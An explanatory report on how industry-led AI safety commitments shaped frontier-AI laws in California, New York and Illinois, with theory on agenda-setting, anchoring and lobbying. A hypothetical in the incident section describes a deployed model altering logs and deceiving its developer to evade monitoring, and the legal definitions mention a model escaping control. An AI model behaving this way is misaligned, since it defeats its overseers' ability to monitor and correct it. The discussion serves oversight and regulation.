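# Industry-drafted AI safety rules: how frameworks for pre-release testing and reporting become models for law

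## What developers are asked to test and report, and who can write the rules

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and a developer is the company that trains one and decides on its release. Since 2023, governments have asked developers to do pre-release evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before anyone outside the company can use it. Governments have also asked developers to report to the public or an authority on how they manage risks, what their tests found, and any serious incidents.

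Many of these requests began in a voluntary framework, a set of commitments that a company may join or leave without legal penalty. Legislatures acted later or have yet to act. A framework becomes a template for law when later rules adopt its structure, definitions or wording. A text is industry-drafted if the firms that the rules will bind, or their lobbyists, wrote the first version. Commenting on a draft that officials wrote is a weaker form of influence and does not count as industry drafting.

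Each law defines the models it covers. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Illinois uses the same two thresholds, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Both states' laws also cover only "catastrophic risk", which they define as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes harm from a biased hiring tool, regardless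 of how many people are affected.

### One model, from training to incident

Under California's act, in force since January 2026, a company large enough to meet both tests must already write, publish and follow a safety framework when it starts to train a new model in the state. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, the safeguards that apply then, and the security of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts). The developer must review the framework every year, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The act fixes the topics but lets the company decide what to say about each, so a framework with a very high danger threshold appears to satisfy the wording as well as a strict one.

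Developers were writing safety policies before California required them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, and nine state when the company will run its tests. The timing varies. Anthropic's policy at the time called for a new assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Naver, a South Korean company, aimed to test every quarter. Microsoft and Amazon tested during training as well as before release, so a developer with a similar policy would get its first results before the model is finished.

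Developers usually use a finished model internally first, to write code or help with research, and the public sees very little of this use. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer picks. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

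The main round of testing takes place before release. Testers look mainly for help with biological weapons, skill at cyberattacks and the ability to automate AI research. In an uplift trial, for example, they compare how far novices get on a task with and without the model. Such tests can easily underestimate what a model can do. A model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it, and a user may later find a prompt that gets past the refusal. Several of the policies that METR compared therefore call for testing a version that rarely or never refuses, has had extra training and can use software tools. OpenAI's policy treats even that result as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

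California's act doesn't list required tests or set a pass mark. The developer has to describe its method, follow it and summarise the results. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on paper. Companies that sign it commit to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, but they decide for themselves whether the risks are acceptable.

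Independent evaluators and the federal government may see a model before the public does. Independent evaluators are outside bodies that test a model or audit a developer (bills also call them auditors or independent verification organizations). California requires a developer to explain its approach to outside assessment and disclose how far outsiders took part, but does not require it to use them before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, allows a developer to volunteer access to the federal government for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model. California's definition of deployment excludes access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so giving a tester access does not trigger the duty to publish a report. Giving access to a trusted partner such as a bank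 that wants to find security flaws in its own software probably does, because the bank is then using the model.

A developer must publish a model report, which California calls a transparency report, no later than the day it releases the model. Every frontier developer has to state the model's intended uses, its restrictions and some basic facts such as the languages it supports. Large frontier developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A company may include all this in the "system card" or "model card" that developers already tend to publish with a new model. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages if it describes the nature of each redaction and gives the reason for it. In Europe, developers send the model report to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI regulation, and signatories must update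 the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. Neither California's act nor the executive order gives officials the power to delay or block a release.

An outside audit comes after the model has been evaluated and checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require. Of the three states with frontier AI laws (California, New York and Illinois), only Illinois requires an audit, once a year from January 1, 2028, and the company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy, according to Levi and colleagues. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), treats this requirement as a move from transparency to verification. That seems right, but an auditor could find full compliance at a company whose model is dangerous if the company's framework was lax.

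Suppose that three months after release, the developer discovers that a copy of the model used inside the company has been altering logs to hide what it did. Under California's definition, this is a "critical safety incident" if the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer then has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours under laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. If someone's life is in imminent danger, California and Illinois cut the time to 24 hours. Every other kind of incident on California's list involves actual harm, so under this definition the developer doesn't have to report the theft of the model's weights if nobody is injured.

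### Who can enforce which kind of rule

The same duty can take several legal forms, and the consequences of ignoring it depend on the form. When the duty is set by company policy, the company writes the text, can change it, and enforces it through its own managers and board. In most places, an outsider who spots a breach can do little more than publicise it. In California, however, a developer that fails to follow its own published framework breaks the law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

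A voluntary framework adds other signatories and often a government's endorsement, but no penalty for breaking it. Examples are the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which seven firms accepted, and the September 2026 accord between President Trump and the leaders of six firms. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Concern for reputation gives firms some reason to comply, but it doesn't reliably work. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted policies from twelve companies, and no authority could fine the others.

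A code of practice under a law falls between a voluntary promise and a statute. In the EU, the AI Act sets the duties, and regulators worked with companies and other participants to write a code that explains how to meet them. This arrangement is known as co-regulation. A developer may decline to sign the code but must still meet the act's duties, which the Commission enforces.

Under a statute, a public official can take a developer to court. In California and Illinois, the attorney general is the only official who can do so. Illinois sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and members of the public cannot sue under its act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California does let employees sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger. Statutes are slow, which is one reason the other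 forms exist. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven bills had reached the floor of the US House of Representatives by September 17.

An agency regulation fills in a statute's details, and the agency can revise it without a new vote of the legislature. New York gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write such regulations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's Department of Technology may only recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model, and the legislature has to enact them. A developer that objects to a threshold therefore lobbies legislators in California but can take much of its case to the regulator in New York.

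Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident and preempted state deadlines, Illinois could no longer require reports within 72 hours. A draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte's later FRONTIER Act would set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). California's act takes a milder approach to incident reports and lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of its own.

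### Why the companies are in the room

Developers help write these rules because they have most of what the writers need. The most informative tests depend on a version of the model without refusals, which usually exists only if the developer makes it, and outsiders can examine it only if the developer shares it. Outsiders also depend on developers for the results of internal tests and for information about what the model does when used inside the company. California's legislature cited this gap in access to information among the reasons for its act. It found that companies research the effects of their own technology, that access to such information would increase public trust, and that voluntary reporting had not been consistent or sufficient across developers.

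Developers also employ many of the people who understand the systems best. On September 3, 2026, the sponsors of recently passed laws in California, New York and Illinois, which they describe as the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety, called on the leading companies to negotiate among themselves a framework for pacing development that third parties could verify. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) reasoned that the companies "have the technical expertise" and that AI will probably advance faster than governments now act. They did not propose the framework as a replacement for legislation.

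Governments know some things that companies don't, particularly about weapons and hostile cyber operations, so the executive order has security agencies, not developers, build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The companies also disagree with one another. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of five. Anthropic favours an agency that could block a dangerous release. Google would have developers certify their own models to a body that industry funds and government supervises, and Meta rejects pre-release review altogether. All three know the technology well, so technical knowledge alone evidently does not settle how strict a rule should be. That depends partly on how much risk the public should bear and what it should give up to avoid it, and developers have their own interest in how those questions are answered.

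### Main texts, 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: White House voluntary commitments
- September 2023: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy
- May 2024: Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul
- August 2024: EU AI Act enters into force
- July 2025: EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice
- September 2025: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53)
- December 2025: New York's RAISE Act, with final amendments in March 2026
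- June 2, 2026: Executive Order 14409
- July 6, 2026: Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)
- July 23, 2026: FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in the US House
- September 29, 2026: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

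## How a voluntary framework becomes a template for law

An earlier text counts as a template only if the people who write the later rule borrow from it. Resemblance alone isn't enough, since two legislatures might independently require accident reports because accidents are an obvious thing to ask about.

A voluntary framework can enter the law by four routes:

- A statute makes compulsory what companies already do.
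- One legislature copies another's text, including whatever that text took from industry.
- A law accepts compliance with an outside framework as compliance with itself.
- Courts treat a common practice as the standard of care, the level of caution a company must show to avoid liability for negligence.

The American laws on frontier models came about mainly through compulsion and copying.

### From promise to duty

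The seven companies that accepted the White House commitments in July 2023 intended them to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Under the eight commitments, the companies would have insiders and outsiders attack major new models to find their weaknesses (red-teaming). They would also protect unreleased model weights, publish a report on each significant new model, share information about risks, reward outsiders who found flaws, develop watermarks for AI-generated images and sound, study societal risks such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer. The clause on duration does not specify whether a state law would count. The acts in California, New York and Illinois don't deal with watermarks or bias, so a company could hardly argue that they have replaced all eight commitments.

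Two months after the eight promises of 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a standing policy on when a model is too dangerous to release. The promises had not included one. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose that level, and describe what it would do if a model reached it. The 2023 promises had already become a template for this second voluntary framework, in which the companies renewed them, in places with the same words. Both texts contain the phrase "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights".

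California's legislature openly based the central duty in SB 53 on existing practice, finding in the act that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks "an industry best practice". Eight of the ten topics that the act requires a framework to cover have a counterpart in the Seoul text, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the role of outsiders in assessing risk. The other two are the handling of critical safety incidents and the risks of using a model inside the company. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into enforceable public accountability.

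California left out the strongest Seoul promise, in which companies committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. SB 53 only requires a large developer to describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model. A company that repeats the promise in its published framework is bound by it, but can later remove it if it publishes a justification.

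SB 53 also contains duties that the companies had not promised, such as the 15-day deadline for incident reports and the protection of whistleblowers. Although the act builds on industry practice, companies did not write the bill. A California Legislature analysis lists three advocacy groups as its source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

Developers had more say over the amendments. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. Late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made assessments of internal use confidential, according to a second California Legislature analysis. An earlier version required audits, but only from 2030, to give the new trade of AI auditing time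 to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final act has no audit requirement. All of these changes favour developers, although their timing after the lobbying doesn't prove that the lobbying caused them.

A veto had also made the bill's supporters cautious. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to carry out safety testing, undergo an annual outside audit and be able to shut a model down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach of "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains how SB 53 applies this idea. Companies hold much of the expertise, so they design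 their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. The public checking still looks like the weaker part. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### One text in three states

New York first wrote its own law, the RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025. The act would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The New York State Senate text required developers to test whether their models posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 after legislators had agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements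 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 repealed and replaced the entire article.

Most of the new article comes from California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) opens its findings with the statement that New York "is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", exactly what California's legislature had written about California. The findings also list the same benefits of AI, including wildfire forecasting. The definitions of a frontier model, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident match California's almost word for word.

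A few small edits make the New York version stricter. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten topics, whereas California asks how it "approaches" them. A California developer can choose any reasonable schedule for its summaries of internal-use risk, but in New York the state must agree to the schedule. New York also kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports. In exchange, it dropped the ban on dangerous releases. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it also dropped the outside audits, whistleblower protections and higher fines in earlier drafts.

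Illinois drew on both California and New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, uses California's definitions and whistleblower rules. Its registration system closely follows New York's. A large developer files the names of its main owners and contacts, pays a share of the state's costs and owes $1,000 for each day it fails to file. Illinois added the annual audit. Anthropic's influence on the bill was of the weaker kind, a company commenting on legislation. It raised concerns, as did the state's emergency agency, Senate Republicans and the group Secure AI. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators responded by clarifying who may audit, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information.

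| Text and status in December 2026 | Safety framework | Pre-release report | Incident deadline | Outside audit | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, 2023 (voluntary) | None | Public report on each significant new model | None | None, but outside red-teaming | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 (voluntary) | Published, with thresholds for intolerable risk | Renews the 2023 promise | None | None; company explains the role of outsiders, if any | None |
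| California SB 53 (in force) | Published, ten topics | By the day of release | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act as amended (in effect from January 1, 2027) | Same ten topics, "in detail" | By the day of release | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (in effect from January 1, 2027) | Same ten topics, from January 1, 2028 | By the day of release, with machine-readable summaries | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Annual, from January 1, 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

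Capitol News Illinois reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first reaches the size threshold, but New York's amended act contains no such requirement. Illinois will require developers to report incidents a year before it requires them to have a framework. The delay probably matters little, since any company large enough for the Illinois rule already needs a framework under California's law if that law applies to it.

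California may soon revise its version. On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations by November 16 on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting. Moses also notes pressure in the other direction from a federal Justice Department task force on AI litigation, whose targets include California's laws.

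A legislature that copies a definition also copies its gaps. New York and Illinois both repeated California's clause on stolen model weights, which requires a report only if somebody is hurt. Neither state used the wider definition in California's chapter on whistleblowers, which also counts thefts that lead to loss of property.

### Borrowed compliance and the courts

All three acts allow a developer to satisfy some state duties by meeting a federal standard. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that opts in follows the federal standard instead, and breaching it then violates California law. Guidance is usually not binding, but if a federal agency worked out a reporting protocol with the companies and published it as guidance,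 California could make it enforceable without a vote of its legislature.

New York has nearly the same clause but requires copies of the reports. Illinois lets the federal standard replace the whole act, but only if that standard also requires comparable outside audits. The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls the Illinois mechanism broader than the other two. It can replace more duties, but the audit condition makes it harder to use.

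The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would go much further. It would free a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could meet the publication requirement by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency or by agreeing to be bound by the requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. That article is the basis for the European code of practice, so a document that companies helped to shape could determine the outcome of an Illinois lawsuit.

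Courts can give industry practice legal force without such a statute. In a negligence case, the judge or jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. What other firms usually do is evidence of what counts as reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the question. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, even though most owners didn't supply them either.

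If every large developer tested before release whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, a developer that skipped the test would struggle to persuade a jury that it had been careful. A developer that ran the usual test would cite it in its defence, which might work even if the test was poor.

The three state acts leave room for such cases. The New York and Illinois acts create no private right to sue over violations, but all three acts preserve duties under other law, including negligence law. California has also passed SB 813, which sets up voluntary audits by bodies with state credentials. Under that law, which Moses quotes, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability, much as industry custom is in an ordinary negligence case. Courts set standards slowly, because somebody has to suffer harm and sue first.

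### The threshold of 50 people or $1 billion

All three state laws set the same thresholds for catastrophic risk: harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. California's findings contain no reason for either number. Because a drafter could as easily have chosen 40 people or $2 billion, the shared figures help trace who borrowed from whom.

SB 1047 defined "critical harm" partly through "mass casualties", without giving a number, and for certain cyberattacks and crimes by a model it set the alternative at $500 million in damage. The original RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". An earlier version of SB 53 had the same two figures and the same odd phrase, as the California Assembly analysis shows. Both bills were before their legislatures in the first half of 2025, so we can't tell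 from the overlap which bill used the wording first. The drafters may also have shared an adviser.

By September 2025, according to a later California Assembly analysis, SB 53 used a threshold of 50 people and referred to "damage to, or loss of, property". The final act adds that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. The lower threshold made the bill stricter, even though revisions generally softened it. An incident that killed 70 people and did little damage to property would have fallen outside the earlier definition but falls inside the enacted one. New York then replaced its own threshold of 100 with California's 50, and Illinois followed.

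The bills also differ in how closely they tie a harm to the developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the original RAISE Act required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. SB 53 requires a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will "materially contribute" to the harm. That standard is easier to meet, and the difference probably matters more than the choice between thresholds of 50 and 100. Developers use the definition to decide which risks their framework must cover before anything has gone wrong, and no test of a model yields an expected number of deaths. In practice, the list of dangerous conduct (help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, escape from control) mostly determines which risks are covered.

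Industry also borrows text from statutes. Anthropic's 2026 draft of a federal bill took the figure of 50 people or $1 billion from California law.

### Copying or convergence

Legislators who each thought carefully about dangerous models would probably all ask for a safety plan and reports of serious accidents, so agreement on these requirements is weak evidence that one text influenced another. Shared details that frontier model rules don't need, such as a mention of wildfire forecasting, are much better evidence. It also helps to know whether a draft became more like an earlier text after that text appeared, and what the people involved said they were doing.

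The evidence that the states copied one another on all of these points is very strong. New York replaced its own article with California's wording. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as modeled on the California and New York laws. Another Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, would have created a public computing service called ILCompute, a counterpart to California's planned CalCompute. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Newsom offered SB 53 to other states as a blueprint in his signing statement. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, concludes that the three laws look like an "intentionally coordinated set".

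The link from the companies to California is harder to establish. SB 53 does not copy whole sentences from the Seoul commitments, and a shared phrase like "unreleased model weights" is weak evidence of borrowing because it is the natural term to use. The most direct evidence is the legislature's own finding about industry best practice. The clause that lets developers publish the required information in a system card also suggests a link, because companies invented that format and a drafter starting from scratch would have had no reason to mention it.

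However, companies wrote safety policies partly because governments had asked for them, first at the White House and then in Seoul. Some of what California called industry practice in 2025 therefore resulted from those earlier requests.

The duties that dropped out may be more informative than the ones that survived. If legislators had independently arrived at sensible rules, their choices should not have depended much on what companies had already accepted. Yet the requirements for a framework and a model report, both already established practice, survived every version with little trouble. The shutdown requirement in SB 1047 never became law, and New York enacted a ban on dangerous releases in December 2025 but removed it in the March 2026 amendments. This pattern fits industry influence better than independent agreement, but the influence need not have come through text that companies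 drafted. A governor who worries about driving companies away will find it easiest to sign a bill that requires what they already do, regardless of who wrote it.

The pattern has exceptions, such as whistleblower protections and the 72-hour deadline. It also can't be tested cleanly, because every legislature has seen the earlier bills. Even the original RAISE Act, according to MultiState, had thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, both of which SB 1047 had used.

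CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an "emerging consensus" on published safety frameworks, citing laws in California, New York and Illinois and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Among the three enacted laws, much of that consensus consists of two legislatures accepting text that another had already adopted. They may have had good reasons, since complying with one set of definitions costs a company less than complying with three, but their agreement adds little evidence that the definitions are right.

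The Illinois legislature, however, added an audit requirement that its templates lacked, and federal drafters soon took it up. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, found that the House discussion draft of June 2026 largely followed the three states' model but expanded the audit requirement, so that large developers would have to undergo an audit twice a year.

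## Why the first draft matters

A firm that writes the first draft of a bill can get its wording into the statute in three separate ways, even though it has no vote and legislators can in principle change every word. The legislature may be able only to accept or reject the text. Even when everything is open to change, the opening proposal may pull negotiators' judgment toward it. And legislators who lack the staff to write a bill may simply use the one a lobbyist gives them. A right to amend removes the first advantage, but it does little for a legislature that has nobody to write the amendments.

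### Take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses control of the agenda in local referendums on public spending. School officials, for example, propose a budget and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending falls back to a level set in advance by law, such as last year's budget or zero. Suppose the deciding voters would ideally spend 6, but would rather spend anything up to 12 than nothing. If the fallback is zero, officials who want the largest possible budget will ask for 12 and get it. If the fallback is 4, the same voters will accept no more than 8. A worse fallback for voters lets officials get a larger budget, because nobody else can propose an alternative.

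The same reasoning applies to rules for AI developers. In a simple example, strictness runs from 0 (no duties) to 10, and current law is at 0. The legislature acts as one person whose ideal is 6 and who dislikes a law more the further it is from 6. The firm's ideal is 2, perhaps because a light law would reassure its customers. If the firm proposes 2 and the legislature can only accept or reject it, the legislature accepts because 2 is closer to 6 than 0 is, and the firm gets exactly what it wanted. If the legislature can amend the proposal freely, it changes the 2 to a 6, and the firm gains nothing by writing first.

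Now suppose existing law is at 5. The legislature will accept only a text between 5 and 7, so the firm cannot get a text below 5 and does best to propose nothing. In general, if current law is *q*, the legislature accepts a text *x* whenever |*x* − 6| ≤ |*q* − 6|, and the firm picks the acceptable text closest to 2.

| Current law | Texts the legislature would accept | What the firm gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
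| 0 | 0 to 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 only | 6 |
| 8 | 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 to 10 | 2 |

The firm also benefits when existing law is stricter than the legislature wants. If the legislature's ideal is 6 and current law is at 8, it would accept a cut to 4, which is equally far from its ideal. For a firm that wants a light federal law, the state acts in California, New York and Illinois are existing laws of this kind, and federal preemption could remove them.

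The argument also applies to laws that expire. In the 1970s Congress considered bills that would have required federal programmes to be justified from scratch at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that the bills could strengthen the agencies they were meant to discipline, because a busy Congress might have to choose between an agency's proposal and no programme at all. An AI safety law with an expiry date would give whoever wrote its renewal a similar opportunity.

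The model assumes a single vote on a single issue, an agenda setter who knows what the voters want, no vote trading, and a fallback the setter can't control. Romer and Rosenthal noted that legislatures may differ a good deal from referendums, since legislators can form coalitions and propose new alternatives. A firm also can't call a vote itself. It needs a committee chair or party leader to bring up its text under a rule that bars amendments, or to attach it to a bill that has to pass, and that person may want changes in return. A legislature can also reject the text and try again next year. If it expects to pass a 6 then, refusing a 2 now only delays the rule by a year.

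However, amending a bill usually takes staff time and delays its passage. Suppose this makes rewriting a technical bill worthwhile only if the legislature gains more than three points of strictness. It would rewrite a draft at 2 to gain four points, but it would have no reason to rewrite a draft at 3, where it would gain only three. A firm that knew this would offer 3. So even a legislature with full power to amend may accept a draft much closer to the firm's ideal than to its own. I think this describes most AI bills better than a strict yes-or-no vote does.

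Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test of their model in Oregon, where a school district could raise a certain sum without asking voters. That sum was based on the district's finances in 1916 and grew by 6% a year. Districts with a low base therefore had almost nothing to fall back on if voters rejected a budget and, if the model is right, should have ended up with larger budgets than similar districts with a high base. Their 1978 paper did not yet report results. Even a clear result would have applied to referendums, where voters cannot amend the proposal.

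### First offers as anchors

An anchor is a figure or proposal that draws people's later estimates toward itself, and it needs no special procedure to do so. *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three negotiation experiments in which whichever side made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better deal. The first offer also strongly predicted the final price.

Attention explains much of the first offer's advantage. In HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, Galinsky says that a high list price led estate agents to think more about a house's spacious rooms and new roof, and less about its small yard or old furnace. Mechanics who saw a low figure for a car concentrated on its worn belts. Columbia Business School's *Surprising Secret Behind Negotiating Win* describes four later studies, which found that the advantage also held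 in Thailand, in negotiations over several issues at once, and for negotiators in a much weaker position than the other side.

A firm's best first draft depends on whether the legislature can amend it. In the example above, the firm should propose exactly 2 if the legislature can only vote yes or no. If the two sides are going to negotiate, the firm should probably use anchoring, opening at 1 or 0.5 and letting the legislature bargain the number up. An extreme first draft is therefore some evidence that the firm expects a negotiation.

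It isn't clear how far results about prices apply to statutes. Many people work on a bill over several months, often with rival drafts in front of them, and most of a bill isn't a number. The maximum penalty and the casualty threshold in California's SB 53 both changed a lot before it passed, so the early figures were weak anchors at most. A first draft could have more lasting influence through the topics it covers. Legislators who start from a list of what developers must publish may debate whether it is complete and never consider whether an official should be able to stop a release.

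*Open to offers, but resisting requests* (2020) finds that how well a first proposal works as an anchor depends partly on whether it is framed as an offer or a request. A company that offers to publish its test results in return for uniform rules might therefore do better than one that asks for relief from state laws, even if the two bills are identical.

Galinsky and Mussweiler also found that the other side can counteract the advantage of a first offer by concentrating on information that doesn't fit it. A legislator who received a company's draft could compare it with SB 1047, the stricter California bill of 2024, before discussing any of the draft's clauses.

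### Drafting as free labour

Many legislators have no draft of their own to compare with the firm's. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, take up the old puzzle of why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a strange way to buy votes or change minds. They argue that lobbying is mostly a subsidy. Legislators care about many issues, some more than others, but have too little time and staff to work on them all. A lobbyist works on a few issues and knows them well, and can therefore give an ally research, draft amendments and a count of likely votes. This helps the ally make more progress on a goal they share.

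Hall and Deardorff compare lobbyists' help to a matching grant, because the legislator has to put in some effort to use it. Suppose a lobbyist suggests a good amendment and the legislator tells an aide to drop other work and develop it. The legislator's opinions haven't changed, but the aide now spends less time on some other issue. Hall and Deardorff think lobbyists try to change minds mainly when a legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt, and they argue that these conditions rarely occur together.

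So a firm whose ideal is 2 would look for a legislator who already wants something near 2 but hasn't had time to write it, rather than one who wants 6. Advocacy groups can do this too. The three groups behind SB 53 worked with a senator who had already carried a stricter bill on the same subject. But specialists are expensive, and Hall and Deardorff conclude that the interests able to pay for them get more of legislators' effort, even if no legislator does anything improper.

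Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, tested whether a shortage of staff and time makes legislators more likely to use such help. He studied the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), in which companies and mostly Republican state legislators prepare model bills together. Companies pay thousands of dollars a year to belong, and legislators pay $50. An internal ALEC scorecard listed 231 enactments of its bills in 1995. He compared these enactments across 49 states with legislators' survey reports of how they spent their time, leaving out Kentucky, whose legislature did not meet that year. The median state enacted three ALEC bills. His statistical model predicts 14 where legislators spent the least time on policy and about two where they spent the most.

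He then looked at 1,236 legislators in ten states. ALEC bills made up a predicted 17% of the bills sponsored by legislators with no committee leadership post, who have less staff to call on, and 7% of those sponsored by legislators with three or more such posts. Among the most conservative legislators, the figures were 35% and 10%, while among the most liberal there was no clear difference. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory well, since free drafting is useful only to someone who wants the bill. Gene Whisnant, a part-time legislator in Oregon, called ALEC "a great resource". His staff was his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week when the legislature was out of session.

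The state comparison covers a single year, and states that spend little on their legislatures differ from the rest in other ways. Hertel-Fernandez controlled for unemployment, budget gaps and public attitudes to big business, among other things. He acknowledged that he still could not show that the same legislators would have rejected the bills with more help.

### Measuring how much legislators copy

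Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, compared the texts of nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014. They matched each new law with the most similar earlier one and gave the pair a score from 0 to 100. The score, known as cosine similarity, treats a bill as a list of word counts:

similarity = 100 × Σ *AᵢBᵢ* / (√Σ*Aᵢ*² × √Σ*Bᵢ*²)

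Here *Aᵢ* and *Bᵢ* are the number of times word *i* appears in each bill. If one bill consists of "risk" three times and "audit" once, and another consists of "risk" three times and "report" once, the top of the fraction is 9 and the bottom is 10. The score is therefore 90, although one bill requires an audit and the other only a report.

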